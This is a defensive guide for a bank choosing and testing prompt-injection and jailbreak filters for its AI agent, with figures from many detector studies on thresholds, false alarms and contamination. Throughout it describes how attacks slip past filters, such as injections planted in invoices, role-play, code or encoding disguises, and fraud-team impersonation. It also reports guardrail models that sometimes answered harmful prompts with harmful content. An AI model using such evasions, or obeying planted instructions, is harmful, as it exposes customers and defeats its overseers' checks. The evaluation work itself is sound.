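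Horizon-Labs, the best performer on the agent benchmarks, fits this account. It was trained on injections planted in documents and tool results, and it caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks and all of those in the simulated shop, although Liu found no text from either test in the training sources examined. On BIPIA it caught only 37.7%. The fifteen detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order, so a bank that picked the BIPIA leader to protect its agent could have ended up with a very poor detector for that job.

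Shared origins don't always inflate scores this much. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) examined two collections that draw on the same body of real chats. When it kept only the test prompts that shared little wording with the training set and used attack strategies absent from it, detection scores fell by only 2 to 3 points. The paper gives this figure in defence of its own detector, but it's still a reason not to dismiss every high score as contamination.

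### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

A classifier learns whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones in its training data. Suppose a developer takes all the attacks from a collection of role-play prompts and all the harmless texts from an archive of business emails. The classifier could then reach a near-perfect score by telling role-play from email, without learning anything about attacks.

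To measure how much this matters, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The texts included jailbreaks, planted injections, direct requests for harmful content and attempts to extract a password, along with harmless emails and ordinary requests. He then trained *probes*, simple classifiers whose input is a language model's internal activations as it processes a text, rather than the text itself.

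Developers commonly test such a classifier by cross-validation. They shuffle all the texts together, split them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The classifier never sees a test text in training, but it does see thousands of others from the same dataset. Fomin compared this with *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, which works as follows:

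1. Merge any datasets that are really the same. Fomin merged two password-extraction sets with identical instructions, leaving 17.
2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Train a fresh classifier on the other 16.
4. Test it on the dataset it has never seen.
5. Repeat until every dataset has been set aside once, then report the result for each dataset as well as the combined result.

His main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUC of 1 means the classifier ranks every attack above every harmless text, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it measures how well the scores separate the two groups but not how many customers a filter would block.

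For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets. The chance of ranking a harmless text above an attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a 22-fold increase. He repeated the comparison on three other models, from Google and Alibaba. Cross-validation gave an AUC above 0.99 every time, and across the four models it overstated performance by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

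The average hides large differences between datasets. Six of them came with an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new texts from a familiar dataset with accuracy on a dataset the classifier had never seen. Four of the six show the range:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, familiar dataset | Accuracy, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts, about half each | 94.5% | 69.1% |
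| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts, about 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The Enron row should worry the bank most. All the Enron emails are harmless, so an accuracy of 82.6% means the classifier flagged 17.4% of them. At the bank's 200,000 messages a day, that rate would produce nearly 35,000 false alarms daily.

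The losses were also hard to predict. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B and an Alibaba model both scored above 0.99 in cross-validation. When InjecAgent was held out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the other caught none.

### Why the gap is hard to close

To test whether the datasets were recognisable, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18. Eleven of the 17 datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognises one of those can label its texts correctly from that alone. This explains only part of the gap, which was still 12.5 points of accuracy on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless texts.

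Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving smaller datasets more weight and training the classifier against a second model that predicted the dataset. They changed average accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, so none came close to closing the gap.

In the remedy that did worst, Fomin removed from the activations the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on unseen data rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. If the 16 directions had carried only irrelevant clues about the source, accuracy should have improved on both datasets. The information that identifies a dataset apparently overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, so removing the first also removes some of the second.

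He does not claim that shortcuts cause the whole gap. When he switched off 14 internal features that depended heavily on particular datasets, the AUC barely changed because other features made up for them. His experiments show that performance falls on unseen datasets, but they give much weaker evidence of why.

Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and gains when buyers distrust existing filters. A later paper, *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), extends the result but comes from the same company. It used 29 datasets and found that the AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 for five probe designs.

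In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, university researchers Kale and Vishwanath (2026) built a classifier that used seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the texts, but not what the texts said. It reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test for injection probes, because injections in that test arrive at predictable moments and make the text longer.

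They then tested ordinary probes on the same conversations with the injection removed. In applications included in the training data, the probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless conversations. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data at least partly corrected this shortcut, cutting those figures to 17% and 11%.

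The remedy may not extend to harmless texts from other sources. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied detectors that read text directly. One detector scored near-perfectly on test data from the same sources as its training data, yet flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from outside those sources. Training on harmless look-alikes almost eliminated false alarms on test prompts the researchers had made in a similar way, but the false alarms on outside prompts largely remained.

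### Released detectors on the same data

Fomin also ran several released products on his collection. The table gives the share of each kind of text that they flagged.

| Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Planted injections | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
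| deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's probe, on unseen datasets | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 6.8% |

The deepset detector catches nearly everything, but it also flags 82.4% of harmless texts, which would make it useless at a bank. A buyer who read only the first three columns of figures would miss this and choose it. deepset had reported an accuracy of 99.1% for its original detector, on test prompts from the same 662-prompt dataset that supplied the training data. The harmless prompts in that dataset were questions and keyword searches, and the company warned that users with other kinds of harmless text should retrain the model on their own. The warning was justified, because the original detector flagged every harmless passage Liu took from software documentation, and he left it out of his main comparison for that reason.

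The table is a rough guide to the other products. Llama Guard detects harmful content in conversations and ProtectAI's detector detects injections, so each does badly partly because Fomin tested it on attacks it wasn't designed to detect. The products also operate at different false-alarm rates. Fomin's probe seems to catch far more planted injections than Prompt Guard 2, but it raises many more false alarms. When he adjusted the probe's threshold to match Prompt Guard 2's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% of the injections and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%.

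He also tested a general-purpose language model as a judge, with four versions of its instructions. It caught between 11% and 93% of the planted injections, depending on the wording. The version that caught 93% told the model to act as a security analyst, and it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. If a supplier's product is a judge of this kind, its benchmark score applies only to the instructions used in the test, so the bank should ask whether the product it's buying uses the same ones.

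The 8-to-16-point gap comes from probes that Fomin trained, so the bank can't subtract it from a supplier's advertised score. A commercial filter trained on more varied data might lose less or more on an unfamiliar dataset. The result also depends on which datasets a tester chooses. If several of them share similar methods, holding one out is too easy a test, and if none resembles the bank's email, the result may be too high or too low. Fomin also didn't test attackers who revise their attempts, the method Nasr and colleagues used to break defences, so a filter with no gap could still fail against such attackers.

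### What a buyer can do without access to training

The bank can't retrain the supplier's filter 17 times, but the supplier can, or can at least retrain a smaller version. The bank should ask for dataset-held-out scores, reported separately for each dataset. The lowest scores matter more than the average, because easy datasets pull the average up. The bank should also ask which datasets the supplier treated as related. Holding out one password-extraction dataset means little if the filter was trained on another with the same instructions.

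Suppliers may object that this costs too much. Fomin's probes took minutes to train, but he acknowledges that repeated training could be too expensive for larger classifiers. In that case, a supplier could hold out only two or three datasets, ideally including the one closest to the bank's own traffic.

To compare results by date, the bank needs only an honest training date from the supplier. It collects published attacks, sorts them by when they first appeared, and runs those from before and after the training date through the filter at the same threshold. Suppose the filter catches 95% of the earlier attacks and 75% of the later ones. Contamination could explain the gap, but the later attacks could also be harder. To help distinguish between these explanations, the bank can run both lists through a second filter with a more recent training date. If that filter catches about 95% of both,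 the later attacks are probably not much harder in themselves, and the first filter probably did better on the earlier ones partly because it was trained on them or similar attacks.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this comparison in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using chatbot data from 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This loss is smaller than many that Fomin found, perhaps because old jailbreaks stayed in circulation. For one of their main sources, the researchers sampled each day's attacks in proportion to their votes on a jailbreak-sharing website, so a popular old attack could keep appearing in later months. The bank should avoid this by counting each attack only once, on the date it was first published.

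A filter built on someone else's language model has two training dates, its own and the underlying model's, and the bank should use the later one. If the supplier updates the product continuously, the bank needs a fixed version for the test. *Gate AI* likewise proposes testing detectors on attack patterns that appeared after the underlying model's training ended. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) goes further and uses newly written prompts, on which guardrails did much worse than on public ones.

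Finding no fall after the training date is weaker evidence than finding one, because many "new" published attacks are old ones with a few words changed. Even when a later attack uses a different trick, the supplier may have seen it before the bank ran its test.

Liu's results suggest that pasting an injection into a test form as a single line is a poor substitute for testing the same line in an invoice, so the bank should also plant known attacks in its own invoices and payment records. For each document, it should prepare two harmless versions, as Kale and Vishwanath did: one with the attack removed, and one with a harmless notice in the attack's place and format. If the filter flags all three versions, it is reacting to the document or the formatting, and the bank shouldn't count the flag on the attack as a detection.

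## Setting the threshold on the buyer's own traffic

A filter that flags every message catches every attack, so a detection rate is useful only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. The bank has to choose its threshold before it sends any new attacks, then run every attack test at that setting. Otherwise it could accept a filter based on the attacks it caught at a threshold of 0.20, then raise the threshold to 0.70 when customers complain.

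### Twenty attacks in 200,000 messages

Suppose that 20 of the bank's 200,000 daily messages are attacks, that the filter catches 90% of them, and that staff spend three minutes checking each alarm.

| Illustrative daily figures | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Harmless messages flagged | about 2,000 | about 200 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 8.3% |
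| Staff time | about 101 hours | about 11 hours |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the bank needs about 13 people working eight-hour days to read alarms, and they see 111 false alarms for every real attack. People who do this all day get into the habit of clicking "release", and every real attack they release brings the true detection rate below 90%. The false alarms also make 2,000 customers a day wait longer for a reply, including some reporting a stolen card. At 0.1%, one or two people can check the alarms, and 200 customers a day wait. The filter misses two attacks a day at either rate.

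The share of alarms that are real is called *precision*:

precision = attacks flagged ÷ (attacks flagged + harmless messages flagged)

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. In the bank's earlier trial, which used 200 attack emails and 5,000 harmless ones, the filter also caught 90% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless emails. Of its 230 alarms, 180 were real, a precision of 78%. For half the alarms to be real on live traffic, the filter could flag only about one harmless message in 11,000.

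Security engineers have known about this base-rate problem since at least 2000, but tests of AI security products still tend not to show it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Where the test data mixed attacks or anomalies with harmless samples, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of it, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the detectors they trained had a respectable AUC of 0.879. It caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions, so if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught.

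The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were designed to look suspicious.

### What a false alarm is worth

Whether 2,000 false alarms are too many depends on how many more attacks the bank catches and how much harm those attacks would do. Suppose it could catch 80% of attacks with a 0.1% false alarm rate, or 90% with a 1% rate. The second setting catches two more attacks a day and adds about 1,800 false alarms. If each false alarm takes $3 of staff time to check, each extra attack caught costs about $2,700. That is worth paying if the attack had a 40% chance of mailing out a statement and each mailed statement costs the bank $20,000, because the expected loss is $8,000, but not if the attack would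 only have put an advertisement in a reply, at a cost of $5.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks can make up a larger share of the cases. Suppose the bank's agent proposes to send a document after 500 of the day's messages, and 10 of those messages are attacks. Checking only those 500 messages, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, would flag nine attacks and about five harmless messages, few enough for staff to read each one properly.

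### Choosing the threshold from harmless messages

The bank doesn't need any attacks to set its threshold. It needs a large sample of harmless messages and a limit on how many of them it is willing to flag. It can then work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of recent messages covering at least a month, including those that staff or existing spam filters held back.
2. Collect a separate set of harmless messages that resemble attacks, such as scam emails that customers forwarded to ask whether they were genuine.
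3. Split the random sample by date, using the earlier part to set the threshold and the later part to check it. Keep copies of the same template out of one of the two parts.
4. Run the earlier part through a fixed version of the filter. Read the highest-scoring messages and remove any real attacks.
5. Set the threshold so that the filter flags no more of the remaining messages than the bank's target allows.
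6. Run the later part at that threshold, remove any real attacks among the flagged messages, and count the false alarms.
7. Repeat the count for each language, channel and document type, and for the messages that resemble attacks.

In step 4, staff need to read only the few hundred highest-scoring messages, because an attack with a low score doesn't affect where the threshold falls. If a high-scoring attack stays in the sample, the bank will set the threshold too high and miss similar attacks later.

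Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, give a precise rule for step 5. For each new message, count how many messages in the harmless sample scored at least as high, then calculate:

p = (1 + that count) ÷ (1 + size of the sample)

The filter flags the message if p is at or below the target false-alarm rate. With 50,000 harmless messages and a target of 0.05%, the count can be at most 24, so the threshold is the 25th-highest score in the sample. This rule keeps the expected false-alarm rate within the target for any distribution of scores, as long as future harmless messages come from the same mix as the sample.

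The bank's limit is 0.1%, but it should aim lower because it also wants 95% confidence that the true rate is within that limit. With 50,000 messages in the later part, that means the filter can flag no more than 38. A threshold set for exactly 0.1% would flag about 50 and usually fail, so the bank could aim for 0.05%, which would flag about 25 and usually pass. If the bank adjusts the threshold after seeing the count, it needs a fresh sample to check the new one.

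False-alarm rates are harder to check for small groups of messages. Even if it sees no false alarms, the bank needs about 3,000 harmless messages in a language to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If it receives only 20 emails a week in Welsh, it should record the Welsh rate as unknown.

Bista and colleagues tested their rule on 39,935 public emails, with a target of flagging 1% of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored each email for phishing. A threshold chosen in the usual way, on a mixed validation set, flagged 4.0% of new harmless emails. Their rule cut that to 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With the older GPT-4o, detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, and they concluded that nobody should use that model at that setting.

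This happened because GPT-4o gave only 10 different scores and Claude 11. A threshold can only fall between two scores, so moving it one step can take a filter from too many false alarms to too few detections. The experiment covered phishing and spam, but the same thing can happen with any general-purpose model used as a judge. A bank buying such a judge should ask how many distinct scores it produces.

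The bank also has to repeat the procedure when the supplier changes the product, because an update to the underlying model can change the scores while the threshold stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this problem.

### One threshold for every source

A threshold that works for the bank's traffic as a whole may be wrong for part of it. *Gate AI* describes a way to check for this. Ryle Goehausen and Marcus Sousa, who wrote the paper, are engineers at Constellation Network, which sells the filter they tested. The company published the paper alongside the product's announcement, but a buyer can use the method without trusting their results.

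The announcement, Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026), explains the reason for the method. Suppliers often set a separate threshold for each benchmark, choosing whichever gives the best score there. A customer can't do that, because live traffic arrives without labels. *Gate AI* instead applies a single threshold to 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 texts. It chooses the threshold with the highest F1 among those that flag no more than 1% of all the harmless texts combined. *F1* is an average of precision and *recall*, another name for the detection rate, and is high only if both are high:

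F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With false alarms capped at 1%, the filter caught 95.4% of attacks and had an F1 of 97.4%. Without the cap, the best threshold caught 98.9% and had an F1 of 98.7%, but false alarms rose to 4.2%. F1 was higher without the cap because about 73% of the texts were attacks, a share inferred from one of the paper's own checks. If the same rates held on the bank's traffic, F1 would be higher with the cap, at 1.9% with about 2,000 false alarms a day, compared with 0.5% and about 8,400 without it. The bank shouldn't let a supplier choose a threshold by F1 on a test set made up mostly of attacks.

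To check whether one threshold suits every source, the method computes the threshold that would give the target false-alarm rate on each source alone. It then subtracts the shared threshold from each of these and takes the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose the bank's invoices need a threshold of 0.85 to stay within the false-alarm limit, while email bodies need only 0.60. A shared threshold of 0.70 would flag too many invoices and miss some email attacks that a threshold of 0.60 would catch.

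The spread in best thresholds can mislead, though. Elsewhere in the same evaluation, the best thresholds for five slices of the data ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, but the F1 scores were all between 98.4% and 98.7%, presumably because few texts scored between those thresholds. The bank should look first at each source's false-alarm rate at the shared threshold, since that is what its customers will experience. It will have to measure this rate itself, because *Gate AI* lists financial filings and very long documents among the texts it covers poorly.

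### When the false-alarm budget doesn't carry over

Suppliers often set thresholds on tidy, purpose-written prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether a false-alarm budget set that way holds for real users. They used four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals, plus a simple filter that measures how unusual the wording is, and ran each with four language models. For one detector, MTK, working with Llama-2, the results were:

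| Harmless prompts used to set the threshold | Intended false alarms | Actual false alarms on real users' prompts | Average detection across 12 attack families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 5% | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| Real users' prompts | 5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Real users' prompts | 1% | 1.4% | 12.5% |

All three rows describe the same detector and the same attacks. A supplier could truthfully advertise 96.5% detection with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, yet the customer would see nearly a quarter of legitimate prompts flagged. Across the four models, MTK's actual false-alarm rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target. The small sample of 200 written instructions wasn't the main cause of the excess false alarms, because samples of the same size from real users gave MTK lower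 rates.

Averages also hid some sharp drops in detection. With Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of the prompts in one attack family when its false-alarm rate was 5.4%, and all of them when the rate was 7.6%. The bank should therefore measure detection slightly above and below its chosen threshold, separately for each attack family, to see whether a small change in the threshold would greatly change detection.

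The bank's purchased filter probably can't read its model's internal signals, so these exact losses may not apply. But the simple wording filter also exceeded its budget with all four models, and other kinds of detector have had similar problems. For replies from two AI models, *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set thresholds that flagged none of 192 harmless ones. When the requests and document formats changed, the thresholds flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. In Bista and colleagues' test on ordinary email, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless messages flagged 2.1% of those from another collection.

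A threshold tuned on other data can also flag too little. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), a phishing classifier trained on the Enron emails had its best F1 at a threshold of 0.98. On a different collection of workplace emails, it flagged nothing at that threshold and everything at 0.002. Even a threshold set on the new emails flagged 94% of them, so the classifier needed retraining.

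### Attacks that score near zero

No threshold can separate attacks from harmless messages if both get the same scores. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, each with a fixed threshold set to flag 1% of a set of harmless prompts. The attacks included instructions planted in emails and tables that diverted the model from its task without using harmful language, for example by making it replace words with emoji. The three detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of these planted instructions.

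The attacks the detectors missed had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, meaning the detectors rated them as almost certainly harmless. Biswas describes this as at least 99% confidence in the wrong answer. That figure is partly a result of the low thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028, because a missed attack must score below the detector's threshold. But the average scores were well below even those thresholds.

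If a bank lets clear cases through and sends borderline ones, scoring between 0.30 and 0.70, to staff, the staff would never see these attacks. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless emails and tables, the detectors still missed at least 96% of the same attacks. On average, ProtectAI v2 gave the harmless documents higher scores than the attacks.

A general-purpose model acting as a judge failed differently. It missed 80.5% of these attacks but usually scored them higher than the harmless documents (AUC 0.91). It flagged only 0.1% of those documents, so there was room to lower its threshold. If the bank's filter detects too little, the bank should compare the two sets of scores the same way. A new threshold may help if the attacks mostly score higher, but if the scores overlap, the bank needs a different filter.

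The test texts were short (half had 19 tokens or fewer), and the planted attacks came from a single benchmark. The bank should repeat the comparison on its own invoices before concluding that a particular product has this weakness.

### Passing an attack test by blocking too much

A filter can score well on a test made up only of attacks by flagging everything. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) therefore measures false alarms with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The researchers compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests, and three people with security expertise helped them select the 113 words most typical of attacks. A language model then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and the researchers checked them by hand. In a typical example, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning.

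The table shows some of their results, including those for their own filter, InjecGuard.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless inputs flagged | NotInject prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| LlamaGuard3 (Meta) | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

PromptGuard would win a test that used only attacks, and LlamaGuard3 would win one that used only harmless prompts. The bank couldn't decide which to buy from either result alone. The deepset detector in Fomin's comparison had the same weakness on harmless prompts as PromptGuard.

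Newer filters tend to do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), one of them, Qwen3Guard, flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Another, Granite, flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. But the threshold still matters. At the thresholds Biswas set for 1% false alarms on other prompts, the three detectors flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of NotInject prompts.

Published false-alarm rates need the same scrutiny as detection rates. Constellation Network notes that its competitor Lakera advertises a rate as low as 0.1% to 0.2%, measured on Lakera's own benchmark after tuning for each customer. In Li and Liu's test, Lakera's filter flagged 12.4% of NotInject. Constellation Network reports a rate of 2.06% for its own product on NotInject, but the accompanying paper implies 2.7%.

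NotInject has also been public since 2024, so suppliers have had time to train on it. Li and Liu warn that it may understate the problem in fields such as finance. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that a low rate of false blocking on one benchmark didn't carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. The bank should therefore write its own version from messages it receives. For example, a customer may ask the bank to disregard her last email and cancel a transfer, or paste in a scam message and ask what to do.

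The bank should report the result for these messages separately, because they are more common in the test than in the post. To estimate the effect on live traffic, it has to weight them. Suppose they make up 2% of real messages, and the filter flags 10% of them but only 0.05% of everything else. The overall false-alarm rate is then:

(0.02 × 10%) + (0.98 × 0.05%) ≈ 0.25%

This filter would exceed the bank's 0.1% limit, and customers reporting scams or correcting their own instructions would trigger about 80% of its false alarms.

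A supplier that controls the filter's settings can also pass by lowering the threshold on the day of the attack test. Suppose this raises detection from 80% to 99%, and false alarms from 0.1% to 6%. If the bank sends 200 attacks on their own, it sees only the higher detection rate. If it shuffles them among 20,000 harmless messages and sends everything through the same account, it also sees about 1,200 false alarms instead of the expected 20. On live traffic, that setting would hold up about 12,000 harmless messages a day.

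## Testing with new attacks the supplier has not seen

Once the bank has fixed the filter's threshold, it can start testing the filter on attacks the supplier has never seen. The results may be very different from those on published attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, a November 2025 study by Richard Young, tested ten downloadable guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 of his own. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, the best result of the ten, but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

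Young concludes that buyers should judge guardrails mainly by how well they handle new prompts. He suspects contamination, but acknowledges he can't prove it.

### What the 57-point fall measures

These scores cover both attacks and harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that let everything through would have scored about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a fall of nearly 32 points without any contamination.

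The table shows the attacks separately. The last two columns are estimates based on the study's published totals, assuming each guardrail treated the ten new harmless prompts like the other harmless ones.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Attacks flagged, public (estimate) | Attacks flagged, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
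| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |

The fall remains for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard but nearly disappears for the other two. Granite's small gap doesn't make it a good filter, because it flagged only about half the attacks in each set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless prompts. A bank that chose a filter by the gap alone could end up with one that is equally poor on old and new attacks.

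The study's table of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445. The table lists 610 harmless prompts but the results cover 510, so the tests probably didn't use the other 100. The estimates above use the lower count.

A bigger problem is that the new prompts were also harder. Many of the public prompts asked directly for harmful content, whereas most of the new ones disguised the request as professional work, such as a security audit or a vendor query. Average error rates were 9% to 28% on the direct public requests, about 55% to 57% on public jailbreaks, some of which had circulated since 2022, and 77% to 97% on the five hardest categories of new prompt. The study's averages imply that the guardrails got most of the other 40 new prompts right, and those included direct requests for harm. Disguise therefore seems to have mattered a lot for both old and new prompts, and it's hard to tell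 how much novelty added.

Some of the new prompts may not be attacks. One of Young's examples is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and an honest customer might well want to know that. The set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points. That is too small to explain the 57-point fall, but several categories had only ten prompts, so one prompt could move a guardrail's score in that category by 10 points.

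Two of the guardrails sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and some of those answers contained the harmful material requested. This happened in 13.6% of Nemotron-Safety-8B's responses and 11.1% of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's. A simple count of errors would hide this fault. The bank should check what its software does when a guardrail returns something other than a verdict. If the software treats anything except "unsafe" as safe, the attack goes through.

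### Separating novelty from difficulty

Testers can measure the effect of a disguise by sending the same request plain and in different disguises. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) rewrote each of 100 harmful requests using three known jailbreak methods. Meta's LlamaGuard-8B flagged 72% of the plain requests. It flagged 50% when a template wrapped the request in role-play, 20% when the request was buried in program code and 12% when it was encoded as a string of letters and digits.

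This comparison shows how much each disguise weakened the filter, but all three methods were already public. To measure the effect of novelty as well, the bank's testers could write four versions of an attack for each goal: a direct and a disguised version in published wording, and one of each in new wording. Two people who don't know which versions are new would then rate how obvious each version's purpose is. The testers would compare published and new versions only where the ratings are similar.

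| Illustrative detection rates | Published wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 95% | 94% |
| Disguised request | 85% | 60% |

In this example, new wording barely changes the filter's score on direct requests but lowers it by 25 points on disguised ones, so the filter has probably learned particular published disguises. If the bottom row had been 62% and 60%, the filter would have a general weakness against disguises, and training it on more recent examples of the same kind might not help much.

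This breakdown helps the bank decide whether to believe a supplier that promises a fix. The bank doesn't need the breakdown to reject a filter, because a filter that misses 40% of disguised attacks is poor whatever the cause.

### Building a private test set

A private test set is a collection of attacks and harmless messages that the bank writes and doesn't publish. The bank could build one as follows:

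1. Take each harm in the requirement and write several specific goals for it, such as getting the agent to send a statement to an address that isn't on file.
2. Choose the attack families, including some for emails and some for documents.
3. Set aside about a third of the families. Nobody uses these in trial runs or describes them to the supplier.
4. Write attacks for each goal, varying the wording, language, file format and number of messages.
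5. Write a harmless twin for each attack.
6. Have two people label every text separately, before the filter sees any of them.
7. Run the main set, then run the reserved families once, at the end.

Step 2 should group attacks into families by how they work, not by the harm they cause. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, recommend this for a benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes tests of AI systems. They warn that without this grouping, famous styles such as role-play crowd less visible tricks, such as odd encodings, out of a collection. They also require each attack to belong to exactly one family, so that two organisations would count it the same way.

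Their scheme covers only single messages from a user. It leaves out injections planted in documents, attacks spread over a conversation and attacks in other languages, all of which the bank needs to cover. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues also note in *Guarding the Guardrails* that existing defences typically focus on single-turn attacks and lack coverage across languages. The bank's list might therefore include false claims of authority, instructions disguised as payment references, requests split over several emails, and attacks that switch language halfway through.

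The reserved attack families matter most if the filter fails the first round. The supplier will ask for examples, and its next version will probably catch them and close variants. Suppose detection rises from 80% to 97% on the families the supplier has seen, but only from 70% to 71% on the reserved ones. The filter has then learned the examples without getting much better at stopping unfamiliar attacks. Fomin held out whole datasets for the same reason.

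Like the harmless documents in the replay test, a twin keeps everything about the attack except its purpose. If the attack is an email that impersonates the fraud team and demands a customer's statement, the twin could be an email in which a member of the fraud team asks how customers can order statements. The bank should count the pairs in which the filter flags the attack and passes the twin. A filter that flags 90 of 100 attacks and 40 of their 100 twins gets at most 60 pairs right.

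#### Labelling

The two labellers decide whether each text is an attack, and the bank rewrites or drops any text they can't agree on. Researchers often report agreement as *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two labellers each mark half the texts as attacks, they would agree on about half by chance. Agreement on 95% would then give a kappa of (0.95 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.90. Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for his new prompts. Even a kappa this high doesn't rule out debatable labels that both labellers happened to share.

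If the bank's own records don't show whether an attack succeeded, a person or a model has to judge it after the test. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their automated judges against people on 600 responses in *AI Security Leaderboard*. The judges wrongly reported success for 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. A bank that relied on judges like these would overestimate its filter, so people should also read a sample of the attacks judged to have failed.

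#### Keeping the attacks private

It is safest to run a copy of the filter on the bank's own computers, with no connection to the supplier. If the supplier offers only a hosted service, it can switch off logging for the test account, though the bank has to trust that it has done so. Otherwise, the supplier can keep a copy of every attack, which is another reason to send the reserved families last.

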